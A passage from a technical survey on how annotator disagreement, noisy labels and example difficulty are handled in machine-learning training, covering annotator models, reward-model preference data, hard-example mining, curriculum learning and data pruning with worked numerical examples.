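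The oldest alternative to counting votes is Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is. In its usual form, it starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator gives each label when a given answer is correct. It then recomputes the probable answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. For a yes-or-no question where an annotator is equally accurate on both answers, a vote from someone who is right with probability q has a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). If the six people who said "offensive" are right 65% of the time and the four who said "not offensive" are right 80% of the time, their total weights are 3.7 and 5.5, and the method gives "not offensive" a probability of 86%. If all ten are right 70% of the time, it gives "offensive" a probability of 84%.

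Weighting annotators by their accuracy on other items can recover the right answer from a minority, but only if the minority is much more accurate than the majority on those items. In the Linda problem, suppose the 15 people who chose correctly are right 95% of the time on other questions and the other 85 are right 70% of the time. The total weights are then 44 for the right answer and 72 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer still wins. The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which isn't true when a question leads many of them to the same wrong answer.

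GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, estimates annotators' skill and items' difficulty together. It sets the probability of a correct label to σ(a·e), where a is the annotator's skill and e is how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when e = 1 and 55% of the time when e = 0.1. Like the choice model with a positive β, GLAD can represent a difficult item but not one that misleads most competent people.

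A newer approach models each annotator instead of looking for one true answer. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained networks with a separate output for every annotator. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, report that such models can match or beat models trained on combined labels and give better estimates of uncertainty. They also describe an earlier comparison by Öhman and Koufakou, in which models trained on single labels could do better at picking categories, while soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of votes. This difference may help explain why Jamison and Gurevych, who scored only the chosen label or average rating, found no consistent benefit from soft labels.

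### Split votes on chatbot answers

Annotators often disagree about the preference pairs used to train chatbots. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators for each of about 12,000. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out items with high disagreement.

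The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing several per pair. They listed the amount of detail as a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an unclear request in about a fifth of each. They listed errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others, in 14% and 24% respectively. These figures rest on the researchers' own reading, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. Still, the figures suggest that deleting split votes from such data removes more differences of taste than mistakes.

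Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle these pairs by training one on the combined scores in HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness from 1 to 5. On new pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 when each answer was strongly preferred by some annotators. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 0.86. A chatbot tuned with this reward model would learn to favor one group's preferred answer almost as strongly as an answer everyone preferred.

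Training on every annotator's label separately reduced the average gap to 0.68 on pairs with an agreed winner and 0.34 on ties, but the researchers found that the models still treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones. Keeping all the votes on a training pair shows the model how people split on that pair. To predict a split on a new pair, the model also has to identify from the text what divides people, and a single score per answer cannot represent that.

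Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Given one random pair of answers that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to rank the disputed pair as more divisive. For evaluation, however, the researchers recommend removing items on which people disagree, and they developed a method to find them. Language models acting as judges consistently picked a winner on such items, which penalized chatbots for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Items with split votes can thus be worth keeping in training data if the model can represent disagreement, even though they may be worth removing from a test that allows only one winner.

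Collecting more votes is expensive, so a developer might instead ask a language model to predict how people would split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers, comparing ordinary chat models with models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On items where the minority had between a third and half of the votes, the reasoning models came closer to the true split in only 18% of the comparisons. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, they came closer in 62%.

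Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer may be a poor fit for questions with several valid ones. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step did improve their estimates in 70% of the comparisons on contested items. The reasoning models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models based on it, so newer ones may do better. The result suggests that if developers replace human annotators with a reasoning model, an item that would have split the annotators 6–4 could get a confident label before any filter is applied.

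### Filtering people instead of items

Developers also filter out whole annotators, usually to remove spammers, who click through a task without doing it. Many methods identify spammers by how much their labels differ from everyone else's. This is a kind of choice-based filtering that uses the other annotators' labels as the standard, and it can mistake a dissenter for a spammer.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered had several labels per item and still included the spammers' answers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experiences at work. The datasets' creators had identified the spammers using attention checks and other information. Fleisig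 and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common methods, removed those with the lowest scores, and compared the remaining annotators' average labels with those of the genuine annotators.

The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-ranked 2% to 4% of annotators. Beyond about 5%, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators under every method, and the variety of opinions usually shrank. On the crowdworker survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the annotators, so a filter that removes only 2% to 4% leaves most of them in, while a stricter one removes more genuine annotators who disagree with the majority.

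The methods fail partly because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. In both datasets, most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. On a subjective task, this repetition can make them look unusually reliable. If each genuine annotator says "no" to 60% of the questions, independently of the others, two of them agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a spammer who always says "no" agrees with each of them 60% of the time. A filter that ranks people by raw agreement would remove the genuine annotators first.

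Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence, such as the time a person spends on each item or their accuracy on test questions with a clear right answer. These questions check whether someone is paying attention without penalizing unusual opinions elsewhere. The two datasets cover only safety ratings and an opinion survey, so the 5% limit may not apply to tasks with right answers, where dissent is more often a mistake.

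### Separating carelessness from group differences

Information about the annotators can also help to separate dissent from carelessness. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) modified MACE, one of the three methods that Fleisig and colleagues tested. MACE assumes that each item has one true label and that an annotator either gives that label or "spams", meaning they give a label not based on the item. It estimates how often each annotator spams. NUTMEG instead gives each group of annotators its own true label for each item, so annotators who disagree with the majority still count as competent unless they also keep disagreeing with their own group.

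The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators spammed. As the groups disagreed more, earlier methods became worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of individual competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer using MACE could therefore mistake a group's different view for carelessness.

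NUTMEG needs enough votes from each group. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's view when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but a 10% minority would require more than 15. If annotators are assigned at random, 59% of items with five labels will have none from a 10% minority. Recruiting more people from small groups would help more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

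Ivey and colleagues then trained models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and compared their predictions with the ratings of people who had not contributed to training. For politeness, models trained on labels cleaned by NUTMEG predicted each group's ratings better than those trained on majority labels or MACE's labels, and better than a model with a separate output for every annotator. Majority labels also often worked better than every annotator's labels, which suggests that keeping all disagreement can preserve too much noise. For offensiveness, the methods didn't differ significantly. The researchers found that people disagreed for reasons unrelated to the available groups, such as whether vulgar language in an encouraging comment made it offensive.

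The simulation favors NUTMEG because it assumes, as NUTMEG does, that each group has a single view. The simulated spammers also answered at random, unlike many of the real ones that Fleisig and colleagues studied. NUTMEG still treats disagreement within a group as error. If most members of a group are misled by an item, it records their mistake as the group's true label and lowers its estimate of the reliability of those who answered correctly.

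### Blanks, abstentions and labeling habits

Some disagreement comes from how annotators fill in the form. Öhman and colleagues examined emotion labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant labeled an emotion in only 184 passages, while the other two labeled 1,593 and 1,369. On a scale from 0 to 1, this assistant's agreement with each of the others was about 0.08 over the whole book, but 0.39 and 0.38 on the 184 passages alone. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from blanks, which did not mean that a passage lacked emotion, since the form had a separate option for that.

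The higher scores may still overstate how well the assistants agreed, because the other two assistants also agreed more with each other on those 184 passages (0.49) than over the whole book (0.38). The third assistant apparently labeled passages that were clearer for everyone, so filtering by who responded also selected easier passages. In earlier experiments by Öhman and Koufakou, removing this assistant's labels slightly lowered the trained model's accuracy.

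Even a soft label can hide such differences. Suppose one annotator marks a passage as fear and anticipation, a second marks only fear, and a third says it contains no emotion. The soft label is two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation. The label is the same if two annotators mark only fear and the third marks only anticipation. If the third annotator instead leaves the passage blank, counting the blank as a "no" again gives two thirds for fear, and a filter for low agreement could delete the passage even though everyone who answered chose fear.

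Öhman and colleagues found other such habits in GoEmotions, a dataset with 211,225 judgments by 82 raters. Some raters chose more emotions per text than others who judged the same texts. Raters also differed in whether they combined similar labels, such as anger and annoyance, even after the researchers accounted for how many labels each person used overall. Raters could mark a text as very unclear instead of choosing an emotion. Some never did, while one did so for about 12.6% of their texts. Öhman and colleagues recommend storing each annotator's original answers under an anonymous identifier and keeping blanks separate from negative answers. A developer can then calculate soft labels or apply a filter without losing the original votes.

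## Weighting and ordering examples by difficulty during training

A developer who keeps every example can still choose when and how much the model trains on each one. Hard-example mining concentrates on the examples the model currently gets wrong, while curriculum learning takes the opposite approach, starting with easy examples and adding harder ones later. Both usually define difficulty relative to the model being trained and often measure it by that model's loss, which is high for both informative and mislabeled examples.

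### Concentrating on hard examples

Hard-example mining developed in object detection, where a program finds and names the objects in a photograph. The detector examines many regions of each image, nearly all of which show only background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the ratio at up to 100,000 background regions per object in older detectors and around 70 in newer ones. A detector trained on random regions spends most of its training on regions such as sky and grass, which it soon learns to classify correctly. In the 1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector, collected the background regions it mistook for faces, added them to the training set and trained it again.

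Repeating that cycle is too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore search for hard examples within each update. Their algorithm takes two images with about 4,000 candidate regions and computes the loss on every region. Where regions largely overlap, it keeps only the one with the highest loss. It then selects the 128 regions with the highest losses from those that remain and updates the network on them.

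Selecting hard regions during training raised mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 67.2 to 69.9 on the VOC 2007 benchmark, from 65.7 to 69.8 on VOC 2012, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the harder COCO benchmark. Training on 2,048 regions per update without selecting hard ones reached 68.7 on VOC 2007, so the gain did not come only from using more regions.

The usual detector was trained only on background regions that overlapped an object by at least 10%, because these seemed the most confusing. With the smaller of two networks, dropping this rule lowered the VOC 2007 score from 59.6 to 57.2, while replacing it with selection by loss raised the score to 62.0. Shrivastava and colleagues think the rule missed some rare but important background regions that were hard for the detector.

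Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every region and changed the weights instead. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the ordinary loss is −ln p and the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p.

The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right. Lin and colleagues got the best results with γ = 2.

| Probability of the correct label | Ordinary loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
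|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 |

The detector trained with focal loss checks about 100,000 locations per image. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 at 100,000 easy locations and 0.1 at 100 hard ones. The easy locations then make up 81% of the total ordinary loss, but only about 0.05% of the focal loss.

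Focal loss scored 34.0 average precision on COCO, compared with 31.1 for a loss that only balanced objects against background. Raising γ to 5 lowered the score to 32.2, so focusing too much on hard examples can hurt. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, while the best version of Shrivastava's method, which discards easy regions, scored 32.8.

Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of examples with large errors. Focal loss is therefore sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the detector is correctly 99% sure that a region is background, but the label says "car". The wrong label adds as much to the total as 458 correctly labeled easy regions under the ordinary loss, and as much as 4.5 million under focal loss.

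Face recognition researchers had already found a reason to avoid the very hardest examples. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph into a point, so that photographs of the same person lie close together. Each training example has an anchor photograph, a second photograph of the same person (the positive) and a photograph of someone else (the negative). If d₊ and d₋ are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and the negative, the loss is

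max(0, d₊ − d₋ + 0.2).

The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin of 0.2. If the positive is at distance 0.5, the network learns nothing from a negative at 0.9, while a negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1 and one at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.4. Schroff and colleagues call the negative at 0.6 *semi-hard* because it is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin.

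Schroff and colleagues found that training on the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early on, placing every face at the same point. All distances in a collapsed network are zero, so the loss is always 0.2. Collapsing therefore lowers the loss when the negative is closer than the positive, but raises it for any semi-hard negative. They also warn that mislabeled and badly photographed faces would dominate if they searched the whole training set for the hardest examples, so they searched batches of about 1,800 faces instead. The full system reached 99.63% accuracy on a standard test and cut the error rate by 30% compared with the best published result, but they give no separate figure for the effect of choosing semi-hard negatives.

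### Starting with easy examples

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed starting with easier examples, inspired by the way schools teach. Their definition requires the mix of examples to become more varied over time. Each example also has a weight between 0 and 1 that never falls during training and ends at 1, so hard examples are delayed but never removed.

One experiment by Bengio and colleagues in effect tested a filter. They drew 50 points from two overlapping groups and trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. The error rate averaged 17.1% with all the points and 16.3% after they removed those on the wrong side of the best possible boundary. No classifier can get below 15.9% on this task, so the filter removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. They acknowledge that difficult examples could in principle be more informative, but think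 these ones mostly confused the learner. Their filter had an unusual advantage because it used the best possible boundary to decide which points to remove.

Another experiment tested the order of examples by training a network to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network did best when it spent the first half of training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full variety of shapes. Mixing the two sets from the start gave worse results, so the extra images alone did not explain the benefit. Training only on the simple shapes gave poor results, which suggests that the network eventually needed the hard examples.

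Most datasets are not sorted by difficulty. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) use the learner's loss to order the examples. Their algorithm trains only on examples with a loss below a threshold, 1/K, and raises the threshold by 30% each round until it trains on all of them. The first round uses more than half of the data.

Self-paced learning was tested on models that also have to infer something hidden, such as where in a DNA sequence a pattern begins. These models can get stuck in a poor solution. In working out which nouns in a text refer to the same thing, it found a significantly better solution than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40 runs and a worse one in one. On DNA sequences for five proteins, it lowered test error from 35.4% to 30.8% for one protein, where the standard algorithm had got stuck, and made little difference for the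 other four.

Relying on the learner's own loss is risky when most labels are wrong. In the Linda problem, the correct labels have a higher loss than the wrong ones (1.90 against 0.16), so a threshold of 1 would leave only the 85 wrong labels in the next round. Training on these would make the model more confident in the wrong answer and raise the loss on the correct labels further, delaying their return. When they eventually returned, the wrong labels would still outnumber them 85 to 15.

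### When the order matters

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test these ideas. They scored each image by how often models trained without it predicted its label correctly. They then trained new models on a growing share of the images, adding them easiest first, hardest first or in random order, and tried 180 schedules for each order.

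Wu and colleagues found that, with ordinary training times and clean labels, no order was significantly better than standard training on all the data. Some schedules beat the average standard run, but the best of 180 schedules will often look good by chance. The advantage disappeared when they compared these schedules with the best results from an equally large number of standard runs. They also found that networks of the same type tend to learn images in a similar order even when all the images are available from the start, which may be why an easy-first schedule adds so little.

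Easy-first training helped when the number of training steps was limited. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it made no difference with 17,600 steps but improved accuracy with 1,760 steps, and improved it more with 352. Hard-first training did not help at any length.

Easy-first training also helped by a large margin when the researchers randomized 20% to 80% of the labels. But at noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules trained only on the easiest 80% and 40% of the data, respectively. These schedules permanently ignored the noisy labels, so the benefit came from filtering rather than order. The researchers did not include a schedule that could do this at 40% noise.

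The best schedules amounted to loss-based filters, which work well on random errors like these. Wu and colleagues also found a benefit on a large set of food photographs with noisy labels, although they ran each schedule only once there.

### Wrong labels and unlearnable questions

Noisy labels have the opposite effect on hard-example mining. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) drew a large batch of examples at each step and trained only on the 10% with the highest loss. They compared this with random selection and with their own method, RHO-LOSS. The table gives final test accuracy.

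| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomized | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomized | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M, images from the web | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Choosing high-loss examples helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but failed badly when a tenth of the labels were randomized. Since the method keeps only a tenth of each batch, mislabeled examples can make up much of what it keeps. It also did badly on CIFAR-100 without any added noise. Mindermann and colleagues also point to outliers, which are unusual images that have a high loss but rarely appear in the test set.

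Correct labels can also be useless to a particular model. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied active learning, in which a model helps choose which items people should label next, on the task of answering questions about images. Since the labels don't exist yet, active learning has to select items by their inputs, and it usually favors those the model is uncertain about. Across eight selection methods, five models and four datasets, active learning did not reliably beat choosing questions at random.

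To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the labeled data and tracked its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, its confidence started low and stayed low. Few of these had wrong labels. Many required reading text, such as the first word on a car, or knowing what a symbol meant. Others were ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The selection methods kept choosing such questions early on because a model is uncertain both about questions it can't learn to answer and about those it hasn't learned yet.

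Karamcheti and colleagues then removed half of the pool, mostly these unlearnable questions. After that, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is good evidence for filtering out hard examples, but the filter relied on labels for the whole pool, which a developer deciding what to label would not have. Karamcheti and colleagues present the filter as a way to diagnose the problem and call for methods that cope with such questions.

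The finding also depends on the model. A person can easily read a word on a car, and a model that can read text could learn from that label. A developer who deletes these questions because one model fails on them may lose data that a later model could use.

### Subtracting the loss that will remain

RHO-LOSS tries to separate examples that a model has not learned yet from those it can't learn. The developer first trains a small model on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the main training set. This model's loss on a training example estimates how much loss will remain after good training. During the main training run, the method scores each example in a large batch by

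(current model's loss) − (held-out model's loss),

and trains on the tenth with the highest scores.

The invented figures below show how this works for four photographs, with the probability that each model gives to the label in brackets.

| Photograph | Current loss | Held-out loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, labeled "cat" | 0.05 (95%) | 0.03 (97%) | 0.02 |
| Cat seen from behind, labeled "cat" | 2.30 (10%) | 0.36 (70%) | 1.95 |
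| Dog, labeled "cat" | 3.00 (5%) | 3.22 (4%) | −0.22 |
| Very rare breed of cat, labeled "cat" | 3.00 (5%) | 2.81 (6%) | 0.18 |

Selecting by loss would pick the mislabeled dog and the rare breed first. RHO-LOSS instead picks the cat seen from behind, because the held-out data contains enough similar pictures to make its label predictable. It gives the mislabeled dog a low score because nothing in the held-out data supports that label.

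On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy after two passes through the data, while random selection needed 30 passes. The held-out model was useful even though it was only about 62% accurate. RHO-LOSS matched the best result of random selection with 2.7 times less computation, including the computation used to train the held-out model.

The rare breed shows a weakness of the method. Its label is correct, but the held-out model was trained on too few similar cats to predict it, so the example scores almost as low as a mislabeled one. Mindermann and colleagues consider this desirable when the aim is average accuracy, since rare examples seldom appear in the test set. They also warn that giving rare examples low scores could harm performance on minority groups.

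A trap is a more serious problem because the held-out labels can contain the same error. Suppose the held-out labels for the Linda problem are also 85% wrong and 15% correct, and the current model is undecided between the two answers, so either label has a loss of 0.69. A correct label then scores 0.69 − 1.90 = −1.20 and a wrong one scores 0.69 − 0.16 = 0.53, so RHO-LOSS would train on the wrong labels and skip the correct ones.

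The scores would be reversed if the held-out model were trained on carefully checked labels and gave the correct answer a probability of 85%. Mindermann and colleagues suggest a similar use of an unbiased held-out set to counter bias in the main data, but they did not test it. A small set of trustworthy labels might then help a developer find sound choices in a much larger set, as long as what the small model learns from those labels carries over to new traps.

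### Evidence from language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast amount of text. It often sees each text only about once, so pretraining resembles the short training runs in Wu's experiments. Recent studies partly support the older findings. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) ordered pretraining texts from easy to hard, using simple measures of difficulty such as length and variety of vocabulary. In three settings, performance peaked early and fell as the model reached the hardest texts. The researchers then trained new models on only the data used before each peak, in random order. These models did better than a model trained on all the data in random order, which suggests that leaving out the hardest texts helped. The models that saw the same easier texts in order did better still.

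Here, ordering the examples had a benefit beyond filtering. But the researchers chose the settings and cutoffs based on how well the ordered models had done, which may exaggerate that benefit.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three easy-first orders for Pythia, a family of open language models. The models went through the same phases of learning in every order, much as Wu's image classifiers learned images in a similar sequence. Easy-first training was more stable in the smaller models, but the difference was smaller in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw text from each source, such as websites or scientific papers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

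Research has not settled whether high-loss data should get more weight or less. According to *DataFlex* (2026), Sow and colleagues gave high-loss samples more weight in language-model training, which sped up learning and improved final performance. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) instead gives less weight to whole categories of text with high loss. Each category's weight is roughly proportional to 1/√loss, so a category with four times the loss of another gets about half its weight. In a run on 30 billion tokens of general knowledge and mathematics, this did about as well as a fixed weighting from an earlier search.

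These results don't necessarily conflict. A category can have a high average loss because that kind of text is hard to predict, while a high loss on one sample within it may mean the model still has something to learn from that sample. *DomainPilot* (2026) argues that a sample's loss mixes at least four things: new information, noise, the difficulty of the subject and the instability of scores on short texts. A weighting rule that uses only the loss will treat them alike.

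Comparing losses with a second model is still one way to deal with this. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes Selective Language Modeling, which uses a reference model to score individual tokens, trains only on the most useful ones and learns more from the same amount of data. The second model requires extra computation, which *No Train No Gain* (2023) itemizes for RHO-LOSS. The developer has to train the extra model, run it once over the whole training set, and compute the main model's loss on many examples that it will not train on. Developers can reuse the results of the first two steps across many training runs, but they have to repeat the third in every run.

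## Training on only the easy or only the hard part of a dataset

*Data pruning* deletes part of the dataset before the main training run, so the final model never trains on it, whereas weighting and ordering keep every example available. Researchers developed the best-known pruning methods on photographs to save computing time, and at first they found that it was better to drop the easy examples.

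### Forgetting scores and error scores

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgets each training image. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an image correctly and then gets it wrong the next time the image comes up in training. An image's forgetting score is the number of times this happens, and images the network never learns rank above all others. Across five runs, the network never forgot 31% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was 92%.

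The researchers then removed images in order, starting with the least forgotten, and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same when they removed 30% of CIFAR-10 and fell by less than 0.2 points when they removed 35%, but it dropped quickly when they removed images at random. On MNIST they could remove 80% with little loss of accuracy. The images that the network never forgot were typical, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten had unusual features or backgrounds.

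Mislabeled images also get high forgetting scores. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels, the mislabeled images were among the most forgotten, and the network forgot every one of them at least once. With the original labels, removing a block of 5,000 images generally did more harm when the network had forgotten those images more often. The trend reversed for the most forgotten images, some of which may have been outliers or mislabeled.

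Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced a score that takes only a few passes through the data. The EL2N score is the average of

‖p − y‖

over several networks with different random starting points. Here p lists the probabilities that a network gives to each category, and y has a 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. With two categories, a label that the network gives a probability of 90% scores √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, and a label it gives 10% scores 1.27. Networks trained on the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did as well as networks trained on all of it.

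The highest-scoring images were again an exception. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of them, and more after they randomized 10% of the labels. Accuracy also fell sharply when they kept only a very small set of high-scoring images, probably because whole groups of images were missing.

Like loss-based filters, both scores depend on the label as well as the image, but developers use them to delete unsurprising labels as redundant instead of deleting surprising ones. Suppose a model has learned from the 100 Linda labels to give B a probability of 85%. A label for B then scores 0.21 and a label for A scores 1.20. Dropping the lower-scoring half would keep all 15 correct labels and 35 wrong ones, which doubles the share of correct labels to 30%. Dropping the highest-scoring labels to guard against noise would delete the correct ones first, as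 a loss-based filter would. The score can't show which policy is right, because 15 careless mistakes on an easy question would get the same scores.

### Plentiful and scarce data

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that whether it is better to keep the easy or the hard examples depends on how much data the developer starts with. They wanted to improve on adding examples at random, which might require ten times as much data to cut a model's error from 3% to 2%.

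Their theory uses the perceptron, a very simple classifier. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. A *teacher* perceptron with weights T labels random inputs x by the rule y = sign(T · x), and a *student* perceptron tries to learn the same rule from P labeled examples. The ratio α = P/N measures how plentiful the data are. Pruning then takes four steps:

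1. Train a *probe* student briefly, which gives it weights J.
2. Compute each example's margin, m = y(J · x). A large margin means that the example lies far on the correct side of the probe's boundary, so it is easy.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, either those with the smallest margins (hard) or those with the largest (easy).
4. Train a new student on the examples that remain.

When data is plentiful, keeping the hard examples works better than keeping the easy ones. To see why, suppose a learner has to find the cutoff on a line that separates negative points from positive ones. Among a thousand labeled points, only the closest point on each side limits where the cutoff can be, so the learner could do without the other 998. Likewise, once a student is roughly right, any boundary it might reasonably consider puts an easy example on the correct side, so the student learns almost nothing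 from that example.

When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better. An example near the teacher's boundary has only a small component in the direction of T, so nearly all of it is unrelated to the label. Suppose a student averages its examples, after reversing the sign of those labeled −1, and gets one example per weight. Its error rate on new inputs is about 29% with random examples, 21% with examples from the easiest half and 40% with examples from the hardest half. According to Sorscher and colleagues, easy examples give coarse information about the rule and hard ones give fine detail, which a student can use only after it has learned the basics.

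Without pruning, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/α. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of hard examples, the error falls exponentially at first as the dataset grows, but the decline then slows to the 1/α rate. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the dataset grows, the error can continue to fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Random examples add less and less information as they accumulate, but with this strategy each additional example adds about 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

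These gains require an accurate ranking of the examples. If the probe's weights point 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset gives no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. An inaccurate probe selects examples near its own boundary, which may be far from the true boundary.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. When they trained a ResNet18 on parts of CIFAR-10 ranked by EL2N score, keeping the hard images helped if the initial dataset was large and hurt if it was small. They suggest that earlier researchers missed this because their initial datasets were large. Heavy pruning also worked well for a model pretrained on a large collection of other photographs. It learned CIFAR-10 as well from 10% of the images as from all of them, perhaps because it had already learned the basics.

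In the perceptron theory, the teacher labels every example correctly, including the hard ones. The theory therefore supports the claim that a correct label on a hard example can be more useful than one on an easy example when data are plentiful. It doesn't cover hard examples whose labels are mostly wrong.

### Ranking images without labels

Sorscher and colleagues also compared methods for ranking images on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Most methods that had worked on small datasets did poorly. The best earlier method ranks an image by how much training on it raises the network's chance of classifying it correctly. Training on 80% of ImageNet, selected with this ranking, worked nearly as well as training on all of it, but the ranking takes a lot of computation to produce.

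The researchers therefore developed a measure that needs less computation and no labels. A network trained on unlabeled photographs turns each image into a point, and an algorithm groups the points into clusters. An image counts as harder the farther it is from the nearest cluster center. Keeping the hardest images worked as well as the best earlier method as long as at least 70% to 80% of ImageNet remained.

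This measure ranks images without using their labels, so a developer could apply it before labeling and pay for labels only on unusual images. Like any filter that ignores labels, it can't separate sound labels from unsound ones on the same item. It worked on ImageNet, which is already carefully curated, but in a dataset where unusual items have unreliable labels, selecting them would increase the share of errors.

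### Ambiguous and hard-to-learn text

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) made a finer distinction for text. They trained the language model RoBERTa and recorded the probability it gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They called the average of these probabilities *confidence* and their standard deviation *variability*. If the probabilities over four passes are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, confidence is 0.55 and variability is 0.30.

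Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, and hard-to-learn examples are low on both. Examples with high variability are called *ambiguous* because the model's predictions for them keep changing, not because people disagree about them. The researchers trained new models on one third of each dataset, chosen by these measures, and tested them on separately collected questions of the same kind. The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. In SNLI and MultiNLI it is to identify how two sentences relate, and in QNLI it is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The table shows accuracy on the separately collected questions.

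| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86.0% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| A random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| The most hard-to-learn third | 87.2% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| The most ambiguous third | 87.6% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

The ambiguous third gave the best results every time, and even the hard-to-learn third did slightly better than the full dataset. Easy examples alone did badly. On WinoGrande, the third with the highest confidence gave 83.9%, below a random third. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance. It learned when they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

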